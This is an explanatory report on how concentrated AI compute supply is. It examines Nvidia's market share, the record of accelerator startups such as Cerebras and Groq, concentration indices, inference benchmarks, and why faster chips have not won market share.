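# What the record of startups against Nvidia implies for the concentration of AI compute

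## What AI compute is and where its supply is concentrated

AI compute is the processing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Nearly all of it comes from AI accelerators, chips built or adapted to do the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company that started out in graphics cards for video games, designs most of these chips. Since about 2016, investors have put billions of dollars into startups that promised better accelerators than Nvidia's, but those startups still hold a very small share of the market. Their record is evidence on whether AI compute will keep depending on one chip vendor and a few factories. That dependence affects the price of compute and how far governments can regulate AI by controlling the chips.

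### What an accelerator does

A large language model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called weights. To run the model, a computer splits text into tokens (a token is about a short word or part of one), represents each token as a row of numbers and multiplies those rows by the weights, layer after layer, until the last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so an accelerator, which has thousands of simple arithmetic units working at once, suits the job far better than a laptop's processor, which does a few things at a time, quickly. Drawing a video-game scene also takes many small independent calculations, so Nvidia already made suitable chips, its graphics processing units (GPUs), when developers needed hardware to train models. Other accelerators, such as Google's TPU, were designed for AI from the start.

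Accelerators are used for training and inference. In training, the computer predicts the next token across an enormous body of text and, after each batch of predictions, adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks or months, so the links between them matter a great deal. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, and a single request may need only a handful of chips. Mint reports that data centers are shifting from training towards inference, which leaves room for a wider range of processors.

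Inference has two stages, which strain a chip in different ways. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt. All the tokens are already available, so it can process them together, and the limit is usually how fast it can calculate. In decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token it must fetch from memory every weight the model uses, so its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data.

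How long processors wait for data depends on the kind of memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor. SRAM is built into the processor chip itself and is much faster, but it holds far less data in the same area. Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera Rubin Platform* (2026) gives figures for two chips that Nvidia now sells, one with each type of memory. The Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM and can read it at 22 terabytes per second. The Groq 3, which came out of the startup Groq, has half a gigabyte of SRAM and reads it at 150 terabytes per second.

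A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. A Rubin GPU can read the whole model about 310 times a second, so without further optimizations one user gets at most about 310 tokens a second. The operator can serve many users with each reading of the weights, which lowers the cost per token but doesn't speed up any one user's answer. Groq chips can generate tokens much faster for one user, but it takes about 137 of them to hold the model. A full rack of 256 Groq chips holds 128 gigabytes, less than half the memory of one Rubin GPU.

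Much of the variety among the startups' designs comes from how they handle this trade-off. Cerebras keeps memory on a chip the size of a dinner plate (CNA, *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters*, 2026). MatX plans to put most of the weights in SRAM and use HBM for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the chip doesn't have to recompute them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). SambaNova combines SRAM, HBM and ordinary server memory to keep several models loaded at once (Tom's Hardware, *Sambanova introduces new AI accelerator, partners with Intel to deploy Xeon CPUs*). d-Matrix does arithmetic inside the SRAM, an approach called digital in-memory computing (Converge Digest, *d-Matrix ramps Corsair AI inference platform into full production*). It supplements the SRAM with LPDDR5, a type of memory common in phones and laptops, and uses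 no HBM.

### From design to the user

Nvidia designs the Rubin GPU and the software that programmers use to control it, but has no chip factory. AMD, its nearest rival in GPUs, works the same way. Google, Amazon and other large buyers design custom chips, at first for their own use, and some of them hire Broadcom or Marvell to help. According to Mint, a new chip can take years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and companies rarely get one right on the first try.

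The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the foundry for the Rubin GPU. It prints the circuits onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into chips. AMD, Apple and several of the startups are also TSMC customers. Samsung makes the Groq chips (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase*).

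The next step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its HBM on a shared base with very fine wiring. TSMC is also the main supplier of this step, with a process it calls CoWoS. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. A company new to chip design deals with these suppliers early. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has said little about its planned accelerator, but Mint reports that SK Hynix has already been approached about supplying the memory.

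The packaged chip then goes into a server. Nvidia's standard unit for the Rubin generation is a rack that combines 72 GPUs with Nvidia's own general-purpose processors, and firms such as Dell and HPE sell systems based on it. Smaller chip designers have to arrange server assembly themselves. Cerebras uses the contract manufacturers Flex and Sanmina, according to Zacks' *CBRS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise on Strong Cloud Growth* (2026).

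The racks are installed in data centers, which supply power, cooling and network connections. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the chips alone draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. The surrounding equipment roughly doubles that. Most of the big data centers belong to or serve the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Some younger cloud firms specialize in AI, such as Nebius, which is to run some of the first Groq 3 racks.

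Users are at the end of the chain and usually never see the chip. A developer can rent accelerators by the hour or pay per token to use a model that someone else runs. Some companies work at more than one step of the chain. Google designs TPUs, owns the data centers that house them and trains its own models there. Cerebras sells machines and also rents out time on them. Its cloud and services business brought in more than 60 percent of its sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to CNA.

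### Three kinds of concentration

People who call the AI chip market concentrated may be referring to design, manufacture or ownership. Nvidia's position is in design, which concerns whose chips buyers choose. TSMC's is in manufacture, which concerns whose factories make and package the chips and whose memory goes inside them. The hyperscalers' is in ownership, which concerns who holds the finished chips and so decides who may use them.

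Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To compute it, take each firm's share of the market in percent, square it and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring gives large firms most of the weight. A firm with 90 percent, roughly Nvidia's share of accelerators according to Mint, adds 8,100, while a startup with 1 percent adds 1. The US antitrust agencies counted a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated in their 2023 merger guidelines. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is often easier to picture.

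An invented case shows how the three kinds of concentration can move in different directions. Suppose five cloud companies each buy 20 equally powerful chips a year. Designer A supplies 80 of the 100 chips, 50 made by foundry X and 30 by foundry Y. Designer B supplies the other 20, all made by Y. Some years later, one of the cloud companies, C, has designed its own chip. It orders 30 from X, which now has the better process, and buys only 10 chips from A. The other four cloud companies now buy 15 chips each. A's sales have fallen to 50, all now made by X. B still sells 20, all made by Y.

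| Kind of concentration | Shares at first | HHI | Shares later | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A 80, B 20 | 6,800 | A 50, C 30, B 20 | 3,800 |
| Manufacture | X 50, Y 50 | 5,000 | X 80, Y 20 | 6,800 |
| Ownership | Five buyers with 20 each | 2,000 | C 40, four buyers with 15 each | 2,500 |

Chip design has become less concentrated, but manufacturing and ownership have become more so. An earthquake at foundry X would now stop 80 percent of the supply, up from half, and the largest owner's share has doubled.

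### Counting compute

Unlike the invented chips, real chips differ in computing power, so a company's share of the number of chips sold is a poor measure of its share of compute. Shares of spending are flawed too, because chips aren't all priced on the same basis. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the power estimate above, prices an Nvidia chip at what the customer pays, including Nvidia's profit, but prices a TPU, Google's custom chip, at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. Google's chips therefore make up a smaller share of spending than of computing power.

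For power the database uses the H100-equivalent, after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because the leading developers now use them widely in both training and inference. When the database launched, the world's accumulated stock was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and sales since then have added to it.

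The H100-equivalent is based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. No real workload keeps every arithmetic unit busy all the time, and how close a chip gets to its peak depends on its memory, network links and software quality. The Groq 3 has a peak of 1.23 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, against nearly 2 quadrillion for the H100, so it counts as about 0.6 of an H100. But it reads its memory about 45 times faster, which matters most in decode. Unlike an H100, though, a single Groq 3 cannot hold a useful language model. No single ratio can capture both differences. H100-equivalents are good enough for comparing Nvidia with Google, whose chips do broadly similar work, but much less useful for judging a startup whose main argument is that customers should not choose chips by peak operations.

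Epoch AI tracks only the largest chip designers, namely Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so its data don't cover the startups this report examines.

### The startup challengers

Jon Peddie Research, cited by Mint, counts about 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs. Eight startups come up repeatedly as challengers to Nvidia, and they fall roughly into two generations. Most of the older ones were founded around 2016, years before ChatGPT made language models a mass product.

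Two companies of that generation have lost their independence, at least in substance. *Jensen Groks Groq* (Babbage, 2025) recounts that Groq announced in December 2025 that it had granted Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its technology, and that its founder and president left for Nvidia. Avcıoğlu calls the $20 billion deal a purchase of assets. A licence is legally different from a purchase, but most of Groq's staff also went to Nvidia. *Круг замкнулся* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that the remaining company joined Nvidia's cloud partner program in August 2026. According to *Britse AI-chipfabrikant Graphcore wordt overgenomen door SoftBank* (Tweakers), the British firm Graphcore raised about $700 million and then came close to bankruptcy before the Japanese group SoftBank took it over. The takeover was in 2024, and *Europe's AI chip moment* (Harold, 2026) reports that Graphcore is now receiving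 new investment.

The others have had little trouble raising money lately. SambaNova (2026) announced a financing round at an $11 billion valuation in July, and Tenstorrent (2026) announced one at $6.2 billion in October. UA.News' *Tenstorrent raises $1.5 billion at a $6.2 billion valuation* reports that Intel and Qualcomm had earlier shown interest in buying Tenstorrent for up to $5 billion. One reason for the investment may be Benchmark's gain on Cerebras. Newcomer's *Benchmark Backs Early-Stage Startup Tendrils Compute as Chip Momentum Builds* reports that the venture firm, which backed Cerebras in 2016, held a stake worth 20.5 times its first investment when Cerebras went public in 2026.

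These valuations are weak evidence about the chips. *AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Etched reached that valuation in August, a month after shipping its first rack, and that the trading firm Jane Street was both its first customer and the round's lead investor. Etched has also had to broaden its original plan, which was to build the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, directly into the silicon, as Hardwareluxx's *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip* explains. Etched (2026) says its systems now run other kinds of models too. Public investors have been less generous than private ones. CNA reports that by mid-November Cerebras shares had fallen 47 percent from their offering price, before a strong forecast lifted them.

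MatX is the furthest from shipping a chip. It had none in mass production when it raised $500 million in early 2026, and Tom's Hardware Italia's *MatX sfida NVIDIA* gives 2027 as the start of shipments.

| Company | Founded | Design idea | Status in late 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | By 2016 | Chip the size of a dinner plate, with its memory on the chip | Public since May; order book rests on OpenAI | CNA, Newcomer |
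| Groq | 2016 | Inference chip with all weights in SRAM | Technology licensed to Nvidia; now an Nvidia cloud partner | Babbage, ServerNews |
| Graphcore | 2016 | Processor designed for AI from scratch | Owned by SoftBank | Tweakers, Harold |
| Tenstorrent | 2016 | One design, from single card to rack, with open-source software | Independent; raised $1.5 billion in October | Tenstorrent, UA.News |
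| SambaNova | 2017 | Reconfigurable chip with three tiers of memory | Independent; raising $1 billion as of July | Tom's Hardware, SambaNova |
| d-Matrix | 2019 | Arithmetic inside SRAM; no HBM | Independent; in full production since June | Converge Digest |
| Etched | 2022 | At first a chip only for transformers, now broader inference racks | Independent; first rack shipped in July | ChinaTechNews, Etched |
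| MatX | 2023 (accounts differ) | Weights in SRAM, KV cache in HBM | Independent; first shipments planned for 2027 | SiliconANGLE, Tom's Hardware Italia |

At least four of the eight (Cerebras, d-Matrix, Etched and MatX) rely on TSMC, the foundry that makes Nvidia's GPUs. If they took customers from Nvidia, chip design would become less concentrated, but manufacturing would hardly change. The Groq deal, by contrast, left one fewer independent designer but gave Nvidia an accelerator made by Samsung rather than TSMC.

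## How much of the market startups have won

The startups' share of the AI chip market is too small to appear in most statistics. Revenue, computing power and mentions in research papers each give a rough idea of it, and none suggests it is much above 1 percent.

### Revenue

Cerebras is the only one of the eight challengers that is publicly traded, so it is the only one that has to publish regular accounts. CNA reports that its adjusted sales were $230.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. Mint (2026) puts Nvidia's data center revenue at $107.6 billion for the nearest quarter, which ended on October 25. Cerebras's sales were therefore about 0.2 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue. Cerebras expects sales of $940 million to $960 million for all of 2026, which is less than Nvidia's data center business now takes in each day.

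Over the past year, Cerebras's sales rose 70 percent while Nvidia's data center revenue rose 110 percent, so Cerebras's sales went from roughly 0.27 percent of Nvidia's to 0.21 percent. All of Cerebras's growth came from its cloud and services business, where sales more than tripled to $144.9 million. The other $86 million presumably came from selling machines.

Even on generous assumptions, Cerebras would not pass 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue until the third year from now. If Cerebras tripled its total sales every year, as its cloud business just did, and Nvidia's annual growth slowed to 75 percent, Cerebras would sell about $693 million a quarter after one year against Nvidia's $188 billion, or 0.37 percent. Nvidia shows little sign of slowing so far. It expects total revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, up from $115.8 billion, without counting any sales of data center compute in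 China. That one-quarter rise would be about 15 times the revenue Cerebras forecasts for all of 2026.

The comparison is a little unfair to Cerebras. Nvidia's data center revenue includes the cables and switches that connect its chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, computing products have made up 80 to 85 percent of that revenue in recent years. Leaving out the rest raises Cerebras's ratio to about 0.26 percent. Also, buyers pay for a machine up front while renters pay over several years, so a company that mostly rents out its machines can install a lot of hardware before its revenue reflects it.

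The price of computing power also differs between chips. In Epoch AI's data for the last quarter of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 2.5 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300, mainly because Epoch prices TPUs at what they cost Google. If Cerebras's customers got the same performance per dollar as the TPU, Cerebras's revenue, which is 0.2 percent of Nvidia's, would correspond to about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's computing power.

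The other seven companies are missing from the figures. Even if each sold as much as Cerebras, all eight together would take in only 1.7 percent as much as Nvidia. Their share of the whole market would be smaller, because the market also includes AMD and the custom chips.

### Computing power

Epoch AI's sales data leave out the startups, Intel's Gaudi, and the custom chips of Microsoft, Meta and Tesla. They can still show how concentrated chip design is and how much the startups would have to sell to change that.

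Voronoi, a site for data graphics, gives the split for the fourth quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents. Squaring the shares gives the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for design:

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5 | 4,290 |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6 | 467 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9 | 24 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9 | 8 |
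| Total | 4,515,000 | 100 | 4,814 |

An index of about 4,800 is far above the antitrust agencies' threshold of 1,800 and corresponds to about two equal firms.

A startup that won 1 percent of all compute sold, taking sales from the five designers in proportion to their size, would lower the index only slightly, by less than 100 points. Eight startups of equal size would together need about 43 percent of the total to bring the index down to 1,800 in the same way.

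Nvidia's 65.5 percent share is lower than the often-quoted figure of roughly 90 percent, probably because the table includes custom chips that Google and Amazon did not yet sell to others at the end of 2025. Without those chips, Nvidia's share of the compute in the table is 89 percent and the index is about 8,000. Startups try to sell their machines in this narrower market, but the wider one better shows how much of the world's compute depends on Nvidia.

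How firm are these numbers? Chip companies rarely say how many accelerators they sell, so Epoch AI has to work it out. For Nvidia and AMD it starts from revenue:

chips sold = revenue from AI chips × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average price

Figures from Nvidia provide a check on Epoch AI's model. Jensen Huang, who ran the company until November 2026, said that through October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, not counting China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is close for Hopper and about 15 percent too low for Blackwell.

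Chip counts for the other designers are harder to estimate. For Google, Epoch AI estimates how much the company pays Broadcom for TPUs and divides that by an estimated price per chip, based on the production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on a number Amazon disclosed, and for Huawei, on outside analysts. In most of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals, the upper end is about twice the lower.

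Some revisions have been large too. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in March 2026 the group cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to about 1.4 million. Two months earlier it had raised its estimate of TPU compute by 36 percent, although its estimate of the number of TPUs rose only 5 percent, because it now assumed Google had moved to newer models sooner.

Errors of this size matter for the ranking of the smaller designers but much less for the index. If Google's true figure were 50% higher, the index would still be about 4,400.

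### Has Nvidia's share been falling?

In Epoch AI's quarterly table, much of the early drop in Nvidia's cumulative share of compute sold is an artifact of when the table starts counting each company. The share falls from 100 percent in 2022 to 87 percent at the end of 2023 and 78 percent three months later. The table includes Nvidia's sales from the start of 2022, but Google's only from late that year and those of AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from January 2024. Google was making TPUs well before its first entry, and the table omits those earlier chips.

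Nvidia's cumulative share fell by about 9 percentage points in the first quarter of 2024. Without the three designers who had just entered the data, it would have fallen by only about 1 point.

From 2024 on, quarterly sales are a better guide because the table covers all five designers. Nvidia's share stayed between 61 and 65 percent from the start of 2024 to September 2025, and Voronoi's figure for the following quarter is 65.5 percent. The earlier percentages include the old, higher estimate for Amazon, so Nvidia's true share in those quarters was probably somewhat higher. Even so, there is no sign of a long decline. Google's share of the compute sold rose from 13 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to nearly 22 percent at the end of 2025, but the other three designers lost share.

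Figures for 2026 are patchier. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, about twice Google's total for the last quarter of 2025. Google's share may not have risen, though, because the whole market is also growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly sales would have risen from 4.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 to about 9 million by the third quarter of 2026. Google's 2 million would be 22 percent of that, the same share as before. The 9 million figure is an extrapolation, and it would be too low if sales growth sped up during the year.

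### Capacity for inference

Most startups now sell their chips for inference, where peak operations are a poor guide to performance. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, instead uses Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when models work as agents, carrying out long tasks in many steps. In the assumed workload, described in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, each request comes with 262,000 tokens of earlier text, whose intermediate results are already in memory, and adds about 1,000 new tokens. The index therefore depends on memory size, memory speed and the links between chips as well as arithmetic.

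Nvidia's lead is larger in inference capacity than in peak compute. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the Blackwell generation alone accounted for about 73 percent of the inference capacity of all chips sold by mid-2026, and Google's TPU v7 for about 14 percent. Blackwell's share of peak compute was only 50 percent. These Blackwell figures exclude Nvidia's older chips.

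This share measures what the hardware could do in theory, not how many of the world's requests actually run on Nvidia chips. The index ignores software quality, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. The estimate also leaves out the startups, including those whose chips suit inference best, because it uses the same sales data. It does show that measuring inference capacity instead of peak operations does not by itself make Nvidia's position look weaker. The startups have to beat a Blackwell system that is much better at inference than its peak arithmetic suggests. One GB300 has eight times the modelled inference capacity of an H200, the improved version of the H100.

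### Use in research

Research papers often name the chips used in their experiments. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), compiled with the search company Zeta Alpha, counts these mentions. Its 2026 figures combine actual counts up to June 1 with a projection for the rest of the year.

| Chips | Mentions in 2026 | Share of all mentions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 44,715 | 90.6 |
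| Apple | 998 | 2.0 |
| AMD | 472 | 1.0 |
| Groq | 264 | 0.5 |
| Cerebras | 242 | 0.5 |
| SambaNova | 52 | 0.1 |
| Graphcore | 40 | 0.1 |
| All tracked chips | 49,339 | 100 |

The four startups in the table have 598 mentions in total, or 1.2 percent. That is much more than one would expect from Cerebras's share of revenue, but it includes Groq and Graphcore, which are no longer independent. Cerebras and SambaNova together have 0.6 percent. Groq's mentions grew by 49 percent in a year and Cerebras's by 8 percent, while Nvidia's grew by 11 percent from a base more than a hundred times larger.

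Even the 0.6 percent probably overstates how much outside researchers use these chips. Air Street Press notes that papers using startup chips still often have authors from the chip company itself. A paper by a Cerebras engineer who tests a model on a Cerebras machine counts as much as one from an independent laboratory that chose the machine over Nvidia's. Nvidia's staff publish such papers too, but they can hardly make much difference to its total of nearly 45,000 mentions.

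A more basic weakness of paper counts is that they measure how many researchers name a chip, not how much work it does. A student with one Apple laptop counts as much as a laboratory with a thousand GPUs, which helps explain why Apple comes out ahead of AMD. Large AI companies publish less of their best work than they used to, and many papers that use a model through the cloud don't say what hardware it ran on. Mentions of Google's TPUs fell 7 percent in 2026, while shipments of the chips rose sharply.

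Air Street Press treats use in research as a leading indicator of use in industry. Its own data give some reason to doubt this, at least for Nvidia's chips. The A100, which went on sale in 2020, is still the most mentioned accelerator in papers, with 15,327 mentions. The whole Blackwell family has 902, about 2 percent of Nvidia's total, although by the middle of the year it made up half the peak compute of all chips in Epoch AI's data. Papers here trail sales by a couple of years. A startup chip that sold well in 2026 might therefore not show up in papers until 2028, so the startups' low counts are better evidence of past sales than of future ones.

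### Signed contracts

Cerebras's future sales look better than any of these market shares suggest. On September 30 it had $26.1 billion in remaining performance obligations, which are contracted work it has yet to deliver. Most of this backlog comes from OpenAI, which is buying fast inference. At its 2026 rate of sales, Cerebras would need about 27 years to deliver it all, so the company clearly plans to increase its annual sales substantially.

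If Cerebras delivered all of the $26.1 billion evenly over, say, five years, it would take in about $5.2 billion a year. That is more than five times its 2026 revenue but only 1.2 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue at its current annual rate, so it would be a mistake to add the full $26.1 billion to Cerebras's market share.

The deliveries also depend on machines and data centers that Cerebras doesn't yet have. CNA reports that Cerebras lacked the capacity for a broad launch of Ultrafast, a faster service that OpenAI previewed in August. Oracle expects to start offering inference on Cerebras hardware in the summer of 2027, and Cerebras won't give details of a new cloud contract with Microsoft until next year.

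Nvidia's larger rivals have signed far bigger deals than the startups have, and these deals make the market look much less concentrated than deliveries do. Among contracts whose size is disclosed in gigawatts, Air Street Press counts 26 gigawatts for OpenAI, of which 10 are for Nvidia systems, and 6 for Anthropic, of which 1 is for Nvidia. Most of this capacity had not been built by July 2026, and OpenAI's custom chip from Broadcom had not yet shipped in volume. If the companies build it, Nvidia's share could fall quite quickly, but the startups would gain little, because all 16 of OpenAI's non-Nvidia gigawatts in this count are with AMD and Broadcom.

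## Why better chips have not been enough

Startups have often had a faster chip than Nvidia's, at least on paper. A company that runs a language model wants cheap tokens, though, and a faster chip doesn't always provide them:

cost per token = (hourly cost of the hardware + hourly running costs) ÷ tokens produced per hour

How many tokens come out per hour depends on the chip and also on the software that keeps it busy.

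### Kernels, serving libraries and release days

A new model consists of a file of weights and a description of its layers. Before a chip can run it, someone has to write kernels, which are small programs written for one kind of chip that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A poor kernel can leave most of the chip's arithmetic units idle. Developers wrote and tuned much of today's AI software on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so new models tend to run well on Nvidia's GPUs first.

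A serving library works one level above the kernels. It groups requests from many users, spreads the model over several chips and manages the KV cache. vLLM and SGLang are open-source libraries that run on chips from several makers, while TensorRT-LLM is Nvidia's and ATOM is AMD's.

The library can matter more than the chip. At each step of a task, an AI agent sends the model the whole history of the task again. A good library finds nearly all of that history in the KV cache and processes only what is new. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes how AMD's engineers changed the way the library ATOM decides what to keep in the cache for the model DeepSeek V4. Before the change, ATOM found 5.6 percent of the repeated text in the cache, and afterwards it found 96.45 percent. For a request of 142,000 tokens, this reduces the number the same chip has to process from about 134,000 to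 about 5,000. A chip ten times faster running the old version of ATOM would still take more than twice as long to read the prompt as the original chip running the new version.

Customers also want to use a new model on the day it comes out. AMD's MI355X could run the Chinese model Kimi K3 on release day for short questions, but vLLM was unusable on that chip for long tasks for the first week. Engineers had to fix a fault that stopped the prefill chips from passing the KV cache to the decode chips before MiniMax M3 could run properly on AMD's hardware. The system still produced answers with that fault, but it scored zero on a test of school mathematics. AMD is getting quicker. It took months to catch up with Nvidia on DeepSeek-R1, but had an efficient setup for MiniMax M3, with prefill and decode on separate chips, on the first day.

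In September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for $12.9 billion, according to Kyal (2026) in *Nvidia postQ*.

### The AgentX benchmark

AgentX, which the chip research firm SemiAnalysis released in August 2026, is the most detailed public test of how much these software differences matter. The firm recorded more than 8,000 sessions in which its staff used agents such as Claude Code. The sessions used 610 billion tokens and cost over $3 million. AgentX replays 393 of them, keeping the length, timing and repetition of the requests but replacing the text to protect the staff's privacy. The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output.

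Each measured run lasts an hour. The testers repeat it with more and more simultaneous sessions, because an operator can choose between higher speed for each user and higher total output. They then compare output with the total cost of owning and running the system. The replay tool comes from Nvidia, but SemiAnalysis maintains its own version, and engineers from both AMD and Nvidia helped tune the software.

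The main results for AMD's MI355X against Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as of late August, were these:

| Model | Weights | Best result for Nvidia | Best result for AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | B300 ahead; B200 ahead after August 21 | Level with B200 on vLLM until August 21 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | AMD's open-source software failed on long tasks in the first week | With ATOM, better value than a GB300 rack when answers take 40 to 60 seconds |
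| GLM 5.3 | 744 billion | With SGLang, up to 5 times cheaper at 150 tokens a second per user | With ATOM, better value than a GB300 rack at some speeds |
| MiniMax M3 | 432 billion | Ahead of all competitors | None |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | With SGLang, over 20 times better at 90 tokens a second per user | None |

The GLM 5.3 result led Quilici and colleagues to conclude that, at 150 tokens a second per user, AMD's chip would cost more per token than Nvidia's even if AMD gave it away. For example, suppose Nvidia's system produces a million tokens for $1 and AMD's for $5. If $1.50 of AMD's $5 goes on power, hosting and other running costs, free chips would cut its cost to $1.50, still more than Nvidia's. With a fivefold gap, the conclusion holds whenever running costs make up more than a fifth of AMD's total.

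The fivefold gap applies to one model, at one speed, with one library. With another library, ATOM, the same AMD chip gives better value than Nvidia's GB300 rack on the same model at some speeds, although that comparison uses a measure of speed that also counts the wait for the first token. Much of the gap must therefore come from software. But customers can't simply switch to ATOM. According to Quilici and colleagues, most AI labs don't want it in production because it lacks too many features, and the only exception they name is a small advertising unit at Alibaba.

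AMD did better in Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026), which tested three models in July and found the MI355X about 30 percent faster on two of them. The chip was also about 40 percent cheaper to rent. Those two models have 120 billion and 80 billion weights, far fewer than any in the AgentX table. On the third, Kimi K2.6, Nvidia's chip was faster unless many users were on the system at once.

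Nvidia's software has gaps too. Kimi K3 is too big for a single B200 server, so it has to be split across several. For a while, vLLM couldn't combine the usual way of doing this with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. Until this was fixed, AMD's chip was well ahead of the B200 on Kimi K3. Such leads can disappear in days. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, AMD lost parity with the B200 on August 21 because Nvidia and the startup Inferact had improved vLLM.

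AgentX doesn't test any startup's chip, but most startups would probably do worse than AMD on software. AMD makes GPUs, so the main open-source libraries can support its chips without a complete redesign. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) also recalls that dozens of AMD engineers worked through SemiAnalysis's bug reports. A startup with an unusual chip has to write more software with fewer people.

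But a startup can avoid part of the problem by selling tokens instead of machines. Cerebras's cloud customers never install anything on a Cerebras machine, so the company's engineers only need to make a few popular models run well. A customer who wants answers much faster than GPUs can give may also accept a higher cost per token, and AgentX only compares GPUs at speeds they can reach. So the benchmark is decent evidence against startups that sell general-purpose machines, but weak evidence against those that rent out a fast service.

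### The wait between design and sale

A startup has to choose its chip's memory, arithmetic units and links years before the first sale. Etched took about four years from its founding to its first rack, MatX expects to take about as long, and d-Matrix needed seven to reach full production. Software can make up for some wrong guesses about future models, but it can't add memory to a finished chip.

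The work can change a lot in that time. SemiAnalysis used to test chips with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, a ratio of 8 to 1. In AgentX, the ratio of the median prompt to the median answer is 320 to 1. Some newer models also store earlier text differently. The usual attention mechanism needs more memory with every token, but Qwen3.5 replaces part of it with one that needs a fixed amount. A chip designed for older workloads may still be fast at the calculation it was built for, but that calculation is now a smaller share of the work.

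Startups designing a chip also have to guess how large models will be. At half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes. Five Rubin GPUs can hold that, but it would take 2,800 chips with half a gigabyte of SRAM each.

Nvidia also guesses wrong at times. Its older Hopper chips run Kimi K3 poorly, partly because they have too little memory and partly because nobody has tuned the software for them. But by the time K3 came out, Nvidia had sold millions of Hopper chips for other uses and had a new generation on the market. A startup whose first chip doesn't suit the market may have no money to make a second.

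### Fixed costs and proven volume

Most of the cost of developing a chip is the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million. If a generation costs $500 million to develop, that adds $50,000 to the cost of each chip if the company sells 10,000, and $500 if it sells a million. A startup that sells far fewer chips than Nvidia has to beat it by enough to make up the difference, and has to do so again with its next generation a few years later.

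In the third quarter of 2026, Cerebras's gross profit covered only about half of its research and development spending. Zacks reports that the company spent $177.8 million on research and development. Its adjusted gross profit, which is what remains of sales after the direct cost of the product, was about $95 million, or 41 percent of sales. NVIDIA (2026) reported a gross profit of $72.1 billion for the quarter to July, ten times what it spent on research.

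Large customers also want proof that a supplier can deliver in volume. A data center's power, cooling and floor space have to suit particular machines, so a late delivery can leave an expensive building empty. Cerebras expects to raise manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during 2026. It has secured about 700 megawatts of data center capacity for delivery by the end of 2027, while OpenAI alone has contracts for 26 gigawatts. Cerebras's hardware sales were 11 percent lower in the third quarter than a year earlier, and it expects its cloud sales to stay roughly flat in the last quarter of 2026 because it lacks data center space. Because it can't fill its present orders, Cerebras is a hard choice for anyone planning a gigawatt site.

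### Sutton's argument about growing markets

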